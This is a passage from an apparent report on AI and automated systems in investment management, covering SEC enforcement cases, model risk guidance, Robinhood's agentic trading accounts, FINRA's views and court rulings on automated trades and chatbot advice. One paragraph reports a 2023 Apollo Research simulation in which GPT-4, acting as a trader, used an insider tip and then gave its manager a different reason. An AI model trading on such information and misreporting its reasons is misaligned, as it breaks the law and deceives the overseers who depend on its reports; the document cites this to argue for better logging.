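In September 2009 the firm corrected the portfolios it managed in the US, and by early November it had corrected the others. The chief executive found out only that November, when an employee felt compelled to tell him. The firm informed the SEC on 31 March 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and told clients two weeks later.

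The error affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. AXA Rosenberg's companies agreed to repay that amount and pay a $25 million penalty, according to Financial Planning's *AXA Rosenberg to Pay $242 Million Over 'Coding Error'*. Rosenberg paid a further $2.5 million, and the SEC barred him from the industry.

The SEC based its fraud case against Rosenberg on the concealment of a programming error and the delay in fixing it. An adviser can make an honest programming mistake without committing fraud, but once it discovers the mistake, it has to fix it and tell its clients.

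### How a Two Sigma employee changed live models

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, runs hedge funds and other portfolios with computer models that forecast share prices. Its staff were supposed to get approval before a new model could trade. But many employees could edit the database that stored the models' settings, or parameters, so they could change how a model traded after it had been approved.

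Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019. The firm didn't fix it until August 2023, almost four and a half years later.

From late 2021, one employee used this access to alter more than a dozen models without approval. The employee changed the parameters that controlled how much a new model's forecasts had to differ from those of existing models. A firm needs such a setting because it would otherwise count a pattern twice when two models rely on it.

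A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows the effect:

new model's contribution = its forecast − *d* × the part that repeats existing forecasts

Suppose the existing models predict that a share will beat the market by 2%. A new model predicts 2.5%, but 2 points of that are already in the existing forecast. If *d* is 1, the new model adds only 0.5 points and the combined forecast is 2.5%. If someone sets *d* to 0, the model adds the full 2.5 points and the combined forecast rises to 4.5%. A firm that sizes its positions in proportion to its forecasts would then buy 80% more of the share than if *d* were 1, with no additional information to justify it.

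The change also makes the new model look more valuable by raising its share of the combined forecast from 20% to 56%, which could affect its builder's bonus. In September 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the former employee with fraud, alleging that the changes were meant to increase the employee's pay, which was about $23 million for 2022.

Because of the changes, some of Two Sigma's funds and client accounts made over $400 million more than they otherwise would have, while others made about $165 million less. The combined gain was at least $235 million, so anyone watching only the firm's total profits would have had little reason to worry. But the firm owes its duty to each client, so a gain in one client's fund doesn't make up for a loss in another's.

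Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the SEC's investigation. In January 2025, its two advisory companies agreed to pay a total of $90 million in penalties. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the charges covered the known vulnerabilities and Two Sigma's policies and procedures, as well as its failure to supervise the employee. The SEC could therefore hold Two Sigma responsible even though the employee had acted without permission.

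A fairly simple control could have exposed the changes. The firm could have stored every model's approved parameters and had software compare them with the live version each day. If the software found an unapproved change, it would have stopped the model or alerted someone outside the modelling team. This control would have cost very little compared with the loss, as would the second technician whom Knight never assigned to check its servers.

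The SEC also penalised Two Sigma for requiring departing employees to state that they hadn't filed a complaint with any government agency. Such a requirement can discourage employees from reporting problems, which they are often the first to find.

| | AXA Rosenberg | Schwab | Two Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A coding error weakened the control of risk | Revenue needs influenced the cash share | Staff could alter approved models |
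| What the firm knew | An employee found the error in June 2009 | Its own analysis showed the likely cost | Employees had identified the weakness by March 2019 |
| When the problem ended | September to November 2009 | Misleading statements ended in November 2018 | August 2023 |
| Paid to clients | $217 million | $187 million, including the penalty | $165 million |
| Penalties | $25 million, plus $2.5 million from Rosenberg | $135 million | $90 million |

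### Model risk management

In all three cases, people inside the firm knew about the problem well before the SEC acted. Better detection alone would have done little for clients, because someone also needed the authority to make the firm respond.

Banks try to provide that authority through model risk management, their procedures for testing, approving, changing and monitoring models. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the two other main federal bank regulators. It replaced a 2011 framework, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

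The guidance describes good practice for developing and using models. Developers state what a model is for and test it, often on data they didn't use to build it. Experts then validate it, normally before anyone relies on it, by examining its design and comparing its output with actual results. The bank keeps monitoring it, because a change in markets or clients can make a good model unreliable. Models that influence more money or serve a more important purpose get closer scrutiny.

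Validation depends on "effective challenge", the guidance's term for critical analysis by people who can get the model changed. They need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to be heard. The AXA Rosenberg employee who found the error had the expertise but not the standing. An outsider could not easily have found it, because only Rosenberg and a small group of trusted staff had full access to the code.

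The Two Sigma case shows that validating a model does little good if people can change it afterwards without another review. At Schwab, more validation might have achieved nothing, because the firm's own analysis had already found what the cash cost clients. Model risk management can show how a model affects clients, but managers can still decide to put revenue first.

The US guidance is closer to the trading industry's position than to that of ESMA, the EU markets regulator, on whether firms must be able to explain their models. It says that studying a model's theory may be impractical and that comparing the model with others can be more useful. It also notes that suppliers may withhold their code, but says banks should still validate the models they buy.

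The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. An investment adviser that isn't part of a bank can use its methods but doesn't have to.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

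In November, the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these systems. It calls them "Super Intelligence", the term a recent executive order uses for what the law had called artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however advanced the technology is. For example, a basic rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents (OCC, 2026). Knight's losses fit that principle because the router that caused them was simple software with direct access to the market.

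Large banks therefore have detailed but voluntary guidance for their older models and only an examiners' framework for the newest ones. The adviser's duty under the 1940 Act, however, applies to both. A registered adviser who uses a language model to choose a client's funds must still give advice that is in the client's best interests.

### False claims about AI

An adviser can also break the law by claiming to use AI that it doesn't have, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024, the SEC announced its first such cases against investment advisers, with penalties of $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions.

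Delphia, based in Toronto, told clients that its AI used their spending and social media data to make better investments. It had collected some of this data but never used it to invest. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 and then kept making similar claims. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but couldn't support the claim when the SEC asked for evidence.

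Neither case depended on proof that clients had lost money. The harm is that people who believe a system has learned from vast amounts of data have reason to follow its advice more closely and check it less. Under the SEC's marketing rule, advisers must have a reasonable basis for believing that they could prove a factual claim if asked. Clients could likewise ask an adviser what the AI does and which decisions would be different without it.

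A more recent case involves alleged fraud. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) reports that the SEC has sued two shell companies over a fake crypto trading platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors, an average of about $40,000 each. The alleged fraudsters impersonated advisers at the real firms Raymond James and Citadel Securities, and used WhatsApp groups to promote AI trading signals. If the allegations are true, the investors were relying on an AI system that did not exist.

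The companies also made false filings with the SEC. This tactic seems to have become common, because in August 2026 the SEC brought 38 actions against entities it accused of filing false adviser registration forms to look legitimate, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement says the agency's lawyers are looking for people who use AI to deceive social media users and for companies that don't properly disclose their own use of AI.

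The registration check that savers are often told to make can fail if the adviser's filing is false or an impostor is using a real adviser's name. It is safer to find the firm's phone number independently and ask whether the person and the AI service really belong to the firm.

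## AI agents that trade for retail customers

Schwab, AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma ran their own models and owed their clients a duty. It is less clear who should answer for an AI agent that trades on a customer's instructions. Since May 2026, Robinhood, a US broker, has let customers give an agent a separate account and money to trade with. Its terms make the customer responsible for every order the agent places.

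Robinhood (2026) first offered trading through AI agents to people who already used an agent from another company. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, a simpler version inside its own app. Roberts explains in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, about half a percent of all customers. The Information put the number at just over 70,000 in early July and reported that customers were mostly experimenting. Some used the accounts mainly for research, and others compared different agents to see which did best. Robinhood counts almost 30 million uses of its tools a day, or about 200 per account. Looking up a share price counts as a use, so the figure doesn't show how much the agents trade.

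### What the customer connects

To use an outside agent, the customer picks an AI platform such as Claude, ChatGPT or Grok and links it to Robinhood through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents work with other companies' software. The customer then logs in on a desktop computer and opens the agentic account, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The agent can trade only in that account, with the money the customer has deposited there.

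An AI agent connected to Robinhood can see much more than it can trade. It can read the account numbers, balances, holdings and past transactions of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. This can help the agent warn a customer who already owns a lot of technology shares. But a customer who only wants the agent to invest $500 also gives the AI company access to the rest of their Robinhood finances, and that company's terms then govern the data.

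The agent acts by calling tools, functions that Robinhood provides. An early list in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* has ten. Seven look up information, one simulates an order and returns any warnings, one places orders and one cancels them. Because the simulation is a separate tool, an agent could skip it unless Robinhood's software requires a simulation before each order. At that stage, agents could buy shares and sell the ones they held, but couldn't bet on a price falling. Robinhood planned to add riskier products, including options and futures.

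Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", but how accurate that is depends on what they ask the agent to do. In one of the company's examples, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a certain share whenever its price drops by at least 2% in a day, so the agent only carries out the customer's decision. In another, the customer asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, so the agent chooses the shares within the customer's theme.

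### Approvals, automation and stopping the agent

The in-app agent asks for approval before each trade unless the customer turns that setting off, which they can do at any time. An outside agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. In both cases, the customer can quickly stop approving trades without being tested on whether they understand the risk.

Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will run a standing instruction repeatedly, day and night. It may work like the automations described in Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release. Testers could set these automations to run as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal US trading day, and each run could place several trades. With approvals off, an automation could keep trading until the tester paused or deleted it.

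Customers can disconnect an outside agent with one tap. But under the testers' agreement, pausing an automation or disabling the agent prevented new orders without canceling any that Robinhood had already received. If the same is true for customers, someone who disconnects a faulty agent would also need to check for open orders and cancel them.

### Approving each trade or setting limits

Suppose a customer deposits $2,000 and tells an agent to buy $100 worth of a stock that trades at $15 a share. The agent misreads the instruction and orders 100 shares, for $1,500. The Citigroup trader similarly entered a value as a quantity. An approval request would show the $1,500 total, and a customer who read it would probably reject the order.

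A limit on order size would stop that order, but a cap on losses wouldn't, because buying shares isn't a loss. Even if the shares then fell by 5%, the account would be down only $75, or 3.75%.

Loss caps are better at stopping a long run of bad trades. If an agent makes 20 trades in a day and each can lose 2% of the account, the worst case is

loss = 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

Each trade might look reasonable, so a customer could approve all 20. Two such losses would reduce the account by 4.0%, and a third would bring the total loss to 5.9%. A daily loss limit of 5% would therefore stop the agent during the third trade, provided its orders filled at the expected price.

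An order to sell doesn't always fill at the price that triggers it. If the agent has put half the account into one company and the shares open 30% lower after bad news, the account loses 15% before the software can sell anything. Limiting how much the agent can put into one company would reduce that loss. The customer also needs a limit on the total loss, because a daily cap on losses resets every morning. An account that lost 5% on each of 20 trading days would be down 64%.

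Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists controls that include the separate account and trade approvals but no cap on losses. 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股*, published by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that customers can also limit the size of a single trade. Customers can't lose more than they deposit unless the agent trades with borrowed money. Finder, a comparison site, recommends using only money you can afford to lose.

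A customer could tell the agent to stop trading after a 5% loss, but a limit in the broker's software would work even if the agent misunderstood or didn't follow the instruction.

Approval works only if the customer reads the requests, and many customers will probably stop reading them. Ten trades a day over 250 trading days makes 2,500 requests a year, or about 42 hours of reading at a minute each. If the agent earned 10% on the $2,000 account, the customer would make less than $5 per hour of reading, even if the reading were responsible for the whole gain. People also use an agent to avoid this work. And if almost every request is fine, tapping "approve" can become a habit, as dismissing warnings seems to have become at Citigroup.

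A customer who reads every request may still be unable to judge it. Anyone can see that $1,500 is more than $100, but few people can tell whether a little-known chip supplier is a good investment. Participants in the Wharton experiments usually accepted an AI assistant's wrong answers, even though checking them took only a little arithmetic.

Waiting for a customer's approval can also cause losses, because the price may move before the customer responds. If an agent is rebalancing a portfolio and the customer approves the sale but misses the request to buy, the money stays in cash. A strategy that trades overnight can't depend on approval from a customer who is asleep.

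It would make sense to let the agent trade freely within limits and ask for approval only when an order is unusual, such as one above $200 or in a company the customer has never owned. A mistaken $1,500 order would then stand out. If the agent made ten trades a day and one in 50 needed approval, the customer would get about one request a week and would be more likely to read it than if every trade needed approval.

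### Who bears the losses

Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all the risk of an agent's trades. The company doesn't guarantee that the agent's output is accurate or suitable, and it accepts no responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. Customers must monitor the account and make sure the agent is working as intended.

Robinhood's marketing makes that duty look unrealistic. In its September announcement, Robinhood suggests using a Loop to "look for opportunities while you sleep", but it warns in its risk disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Robinhood notifies customers whenever an outside agent makes a trade, but by then they can no longer prevent it.

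The employees who tested the in-app agent accepted stricter terms. If they allowed it to trade without approval, they agreed that they might not see information that the law requires a broker to display. They also took full responsibility for any market manipulation by the agent, whether or not they intended it. The agreement included an instruction not to make formal complaints in the chat, because the agent wouldn't record them or pass them on. Customers' terms may differ, but these clauses show what a broker may want customers to accept.

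Robinhood says that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, and help resolve the dispute. It doesn't explain how staff would see instructions that the customer gave on another company's platform. Customers who use outside agents would be wise to keep a copy of their instructions.

Customers can also lose money to fees, even if the agent makes no mistakes. Robinhood offers data services for its in-app agents, mostly at $5 to $10 a month, with one at $30, and most of the AI models also charge for use. On a $2,000 account, a $10 data subscription costs 6% a year and the $30 one costs 18%, so the agent's trades would have to earn that much for the customer to break even. The same subscriptions would hardly matter on a $200,000 account, but that customer would be trusting the agent with far more money.

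### What FINRA expects of brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers and publishes an annual report on the problems it finds and the practices it considers effective. The 2026 edition came out on 9 December 2025 and was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

FINRA applies the same rules whatever technology a brokerage firm uses. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed system of supervision that fits its business. If a firm uses generative AI within that system, for example to look for suspicious trades, FINRA suggests that the firm's procedures cover the model's reliability and accuracy.

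FINRA also suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which version of a model they used and when. It recommends "human-in-the-loop review" of outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias, but regular checks could mean looking at a sample afterwards, which wouldn't stop a bad trade.

Logs of an agent's explanations can be misleading. In a 2023 simulation by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, GPT-4 acted as a trader, used an insider tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. A reviewer therefore needs a record of the information the agent received as well as its explanation.

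FINRA identifies several risks with AI agents, including that they may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It asks firms to consider where a person should step in and how to track and restrict an agent's actions.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA's Greg Ruppert, described six types of AI agent that brokers were beginning to explore. Ruppert published it on 27 January, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026), after FINRA staff had spoken to numerous firms. Most of the types write software, answer questions, watch for fraud or do similar work, but one analyses markets, develops strategies and places trades. The post created no new requirements.

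*FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), published on 7 December, reports that 25% of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents can go beyond their intended task and compound their own errors. For instance, an agent might invent a company's profit figure and then use it to decide how many shares to buy.

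FINRA now suggests that firms give AI agents narrow access to firm systems, keep detailed logs and make clear who has the authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether.

If that last suggestion applied to customers' agents, it would rule out Robinhood's product, which exists to let agents trade. FINRA may have had only firms' own agents in mind. A broker's faulty agent could affect thousands of customers, whereas a customer's agent can trade only in its owner's agentic account. But many customers' agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model could still affect thousands of accounts at once.

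### What a broker must supervise

Rule 3110 clearly matters when a broker's employees use an agent for the firm's work, but it is less clear what the broker has to supervise when the agent works for a customer.

| | Broker's own agent | Robinhood's in-app agent | Customer's outside agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the instructions | The broker's staff | The customer | The customer |
| Who chooses the model | The broker | The customer, from Robinhood's list | The customer |
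| Who provides the trading tools | The broker | Robinhood | Robinhood |
| Who can see the orders | The broker | Robinhood and the customer | Robinhood and the customer |

Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. The legal analysis *Agents at the Gate* (LexBlog, 2026) points out that Robinhood's terms don't settle the harder regulatory questions. A contract can allocate losses between a broker and a customer, as far as courts will enforce it, but it can't cancel the broker's duties to its regulator.

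Some of those duties already cover an agent's orders. FINRA expects brokers to look for manipulation in customers' trading as well as their own, and in its 2026 report it criticises firms that didn't adapt their supervision to different sources of orders. The market access rule that Knight broke also requires checks on customers' orders before they reach an exchange. Neither duty depends on whether a person or an AI agent chose the trade. So even if Robinhood doesn't monitor the agents, it has to monitor what they buy and sell. The separate accounts should help, because they show which orders come from agents.

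Fraudsters could also easily manipulate agents that treat online excitement as a reason to buy. FINRA describes schemes in which fraudsters use text messages and social media to persuade people to buy shares in a small company, then sell their own shares at the higher price. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is for an agent to consider "social sentiment", and one of the data services on offer searches for shares that are attracting attention online.

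It is less clear whether a broker is responsible for the quality of an agent's choices. US brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Robinhood reportedly holds that hosting an agent isn't investment advice and that an agent's suggestions are like those from the internet or a friend.

That argument is fairly strong for outside agents. Customers who make their own decisions have always been free to follow a newsletter or a friend's tip, and a broker that had to judge every such trade would become an adviser to all of them. The argument is weaker for the in-app agent, because Robinhood selects the models, supplies the tools and data, and promotes it as a way to build strategies. A customer who asks the agent what to buy may reasonably think the suggestion comes from Robinhood.

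European guidance on trading models also leaves unclear who is responsible for the agents that customers connect to Robinhood. ESMA makes a firm fully responsible for an algorithm it buys from a supplier, but Robinhood hasn't bought these agents. The Dutch regulator's proposed sponsor-of-record would at least identify a responsible party for each agent. If that party were the customer, though, someone with $2,000 in an account would have to answer for software they can't inspect.

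A broker could take on the narrower duty of watching for faults that no single customer can see. If an update to a popular model made agents order ten times the intended amount, each customer would see one strange trade, and the AI company might not know anything was wrong. Robinhood would see thousands of unusually large orders from agentic accounts within minutes, and it could pause them all without judging whether any particular investment was wise.

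Such a pause would also stop agents that were working properly, and if the market was falling, some customers would lose money because their agents couldn't sell. Customers would need to know in advance when Robinhood might pause their agents and whether they could still sell by hand.

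## Court disputes over losses from automated systems

Under Robinhood's terms, customers bear the losses from an AI agent's trades, but if a customer sued, a court would decide how far to enforce those terms. Courts have heard few such claims. The most useful cases so far involve a cryptocurrency exchange, a wealthy investor's account and an airline's chatbot.

### Trades at 250 times the market price

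Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers could trade. Its Quoter Program based these offers on prices from other exchanges. The program stopped working, which led to the dispute in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal.

On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost its connection to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade Ethereum (ETH) for Bitcoin (BTC). It sent no error message, because that setting was off.

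By 19 April, few orders were left. The exchange used these to calculate whether customers who had borrowed ETH could still repay it. Because there were so few, it concluded that two customers might be unable to, and automatically bought ETH for them at the best available price.

The best available price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had added a fallback price of 10 BTC per ETH so it could keep running when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 BTC. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ETH for about 3,093 BTC. At the market price, it would have received about 12 BTC.

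The next day, Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoins back. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms said a filled order was irreversible. Quoine pointed to a risk warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found that this warning wasn't part of the contract.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because its two customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void for unilateral mistake if one party is wrong about a fundamental term and the other knows it. A court can also set a contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of law based on fairness, but only if the other party at least had reason to know of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

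The mistake usually has to concern the terms of the deal, not just its background. In an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats bought oats that turned out to be new. A buyer who merely assumes that oats are old has to pay for them even if the seller notices the error, but the seller can't enforce the contract if he knows the buyer thinks it promises old oats.

A court would normally look at what the seller knew at the time of the sale, but nobody at B2C2 knew these sales were happening. Four of the five appeal judges therefore looked at what Boonen knew. They reasoned that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so it could do only what he had programmed it to do.

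The majority asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing, or having reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything B2C2 had learned between the programming and the trades. Otherwise a firm could discover that its program was profiting from other people's mistakes and leave it running.

The trial judge had accepted that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 and keep its software working. Boonen had already lowered the price twice, from a very high figure to 50 BTC and then to 10 BTC, and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. The majority saw no reason to disagree. They also held that the customers' real mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, and that this assumption wasn't a term of the trades. Quoine therefore lost the contract claim. The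 trial judge had refused to make Quoine return the bitcoins, whose price had risen sharply, and left damages for a later hearing.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He agreed that the ordinary rule on mistake didn't fit, but would have set the trades aside in equity. His test was what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was strong evidence of that. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't accept the risk of every absurd result.

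The majority called that kind of test "wholly artificial", because both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at each deal. Traders also need to know quickly whether a trade will stand. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges. Lord Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a trade if doing so would hurt an innocent third party, and nobody had argued that these resales were an obstacle.

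Lord Mance's result seems fairer when the price is 250 times too high, but his test would be hard to apply to a price 30% too high, which might be due to a fault or a shortage of sellers. The majority's result also gives exchanges a good reason to prevent such accidents. Quoine could have blocked trades far from prices elsewhere, or put a clear cancellation rule in its contract.

### When the maker can't predict the program

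The trial judge expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when a non-deterministic system makes a contract without a person involved at the time.

Whether a program is deterministic may be the wrong test. A trained neural network with fixed settings and no random element gives the same output for the same input, so it meets the court's definition of "deterministic", but its maker may have no idea how it will respond to a new input. The majority could learn about B2C2's offer from Boonen's state of mind only because he had chosen the price himself.

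Suppose a trading model learns on its own that asking 10 BTC pays off when an exchange runs short of orders. Under the majority's test, the firm could probably keep the profit because its developer never chose that price or thought about such shortages. The test would therefore give more protection to firms that understood their models less.

Parts of the majority's reasoning limit this problem. The knowledge of whoever runs the program also counts, so a firm could lose its profit if its staff noticed the pattern and let the model continue. Deliberately refusing to look counts as knowledge too. But a firm that was merely careless about monitoring its model would still be better off than one that watched it closely. Lord Mance's test avoids that result because it doesn't depend on how the program set its price, so it suits unpredictable systems better.

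The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, has published a legal statement on harm that AI causes unintentionally. The taskforce defines AI by its autonomy, which includes an unpredictable relationship between input and output, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*. It expects English courts to adapt existing law case by case, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The statement is an opinion that courts don't have to follow.

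### What an investor was told about a supercomputer

A London dispute, Tyndaris v VWM, could have produced the first English judgment on losses from an AI-run investment account. Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) describes the dispute using court filings. In March 2017, Raffaele Costa of the investment firm Tyndaris had lunch in Dubai with Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor. Costa described a fund that would use AI to manage money without human involvement. A supercomputer called K1 would estimate investors' mood from news and social media and predict whether US share prices would rise or fall. Costa later showed Li simulations with double-digit returns.

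Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) reports that Li's company, VWM, wanted no human intervention, to keep emotion and bias out of its trades. Trading began that December. The account reached $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was Li's own cash and the rest was leverage from Citigroup. Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund* reports that the plan was to increase it to about $5 billion.

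On 14 February 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500 would rise, and the account bought $1.5 billion of futures, which gain or lose value with the index. The index fell after high US inflation figures, and a 1.4% drop triggered a stop-loss, a preset level at which a broker sells to limit losses. The account lost $20.5 million, about 8% of Li's own cash, and the index recovered within hours.

VWM demanded that Tyndaris stop trading. Tyndaris then sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million for misrepresentation, saying it had invested because of false statements about K1.

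| Subject | What Li said | What Costa said |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss | K1 would set it each day, using deep learning | He had told Li that people would set it |
| Timing | K1 would trade at the best moments of the day | That was a later goal, and at first K1 would trade only in the morning |
| Performance | Costa exaggerated what K1 could do | He never guaranteed a profit |

Daniel Mattes, whose company developed K1, told reporters that it only produced signals about investors' mood and wasn't designed to set stop-losses. He said it was up to Tyndaris to decide how to act on the signals. If so, a person made the decision that Li's lawyers criticised most, even though the product's appeal was that people weren't involved.

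A court could have settled these points by comparing emails, sales material and witnesses' memories of meetings with what the system did, without knowing why K1 predicted that the index would rise. The loss was weaker evidence. Li's lawyers pointed to the quick recovery and called the stop-loss "crude and inappropriate", but if the index had fallen another 2%, the stop-loss would have saved about $30 million.

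The two sides settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow, so no judge decided who was right or how much human intervention a careful manager should have provided. VWM would have had some difficulty arguing for more intervention because it had asked for none.

### A chatbot's wrong answer about a refund

A product liability lawyer told reporters covering the Tyndaris case that "misrepresentation is about what a person said to you," and asked what would happen when no human did the selling. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, gave one answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

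Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to Air Canada's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt paid full fare, and the airline refused a refund.

The tribunal decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

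- Air Canada owed a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it had made the statement negligently
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement
- Moffatt had lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Moffatt, the customer, won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

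Moffatt over-relied on the chatbot by researchers' definition, accepting a wrong answer when the correct one was a click away. The tribunal still found the reliance reasonable, reasoning that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. A bank could therefore struggle to blame a customer for believing the bank's own assistant.

Other courts don't have to follow the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, which Hedley (2024) called a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, and it didn't explain how the chatbot worked. An investment firm with more at stake would probably provide both the terms and the explanation.

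The ruling is most relevant when a bank's chatbot misstates a fund's fee or wrongly says that withdrawals are free. These are facts about the company's own products, like a refund policy, and the company can check them. Whether a fund suits a particular saver is a matter of judgement, so the saver would need evidence that the advice was careless as well as unsuccessful. The ruling is less helpful to a saver misled by a general chatbot about another company's fund.

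AI agents create the reverse problem, because a false statement may reach only the software. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* discusses a case brought by SKAT, the Danish tax authority, whose automated system had paid out on false claims. To prove fraudulent misrepresentation, a claimant must show that it relied on a false statement. It can do so through an automated system, but showing that someone exploited the system isn't enough. A customer whose AI agent bought shares because of a false advertisement would therefore want a log of what the agent had read.

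### Few rulings on AI advice

As of December 2026, no published judgment, arbitration award or ombudsman decision from the past two years appears to address whether a firm must compensate a client for bad investment advice from AI. Some disputes may have ended in private settlements, as Tyndaris did. Many losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit, and savers may never learn that their advice was poor.

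Other cases involving AI offer limited guidance. Some are about fraud. *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal* (Ruscoe, 2025) reports a settlement with a self-styled hedge fund chief who falsely claimed to trade with AI. Taylor Wessing (2026) describes class actions in which patients accuse UnitedHealth and other US health insurers of using error-prone AI to override doctors and refuse cover, which the insurers deny. The patients' claims include breach of contract, and an investor might bring a similar claim against a firm that promised an adviser's judgement but let software decide.

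Investors can find it hard to win claims over their losses even when no AI is involved. In *GI Globinvestment Ltd & Ors v XY ERS UK Limited & Ors* (2025), heard in the High Court, members of a prominent Italian family and their investment company sued over a failed fund. They had invested about €100 million and alleged that others had deliberately misled them. The court dismissed the fraud claim after a seven-week trial, according to XXIV Old Buildings' *G I Globinvestment Ltd and ors v XY ERS UK Ltd*.

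### What a client has to prove

A client's chances depend heavily on whom they sue. The table gives the usual position under English law.

| Defendant | What the client must show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The advice was careless, unsuitable or based on a false statement, and caused the loss | The advice was reasonable and the market fell |
| Platform | It broke its contract, made a false statement or failed in a duty | The customer accepted the risk |
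| Model's developer | It owed this client a duty and was careless, or made a false statement to them | It never agreed to advise the client |

**The adviser** is usually the easiest to sue. Advisers must use reasonable care and skill, and Simmons & Simmons note that this can make them answerable for a system they bought. Section 138D of the Financial Services and Markets Act also lets individuals in the UK sue over breaches of many FCA rules. An adviser might argue that the AI's independent decision caused the loss, but Simmons & Simmons think this is unlikely to persuade a court in the short term.

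Damages should put the client in the position they would have been in without the bad advice. Suppose an adviser's software puts £50,000 of a client's money into a fund that is too risky for them, and the investment falls to £35,000. If a suitable portfolio would have fallen to £46,000, the advice caused £11,000 of the £15,000 loss, and the other £4,000 is ordinary market loss.

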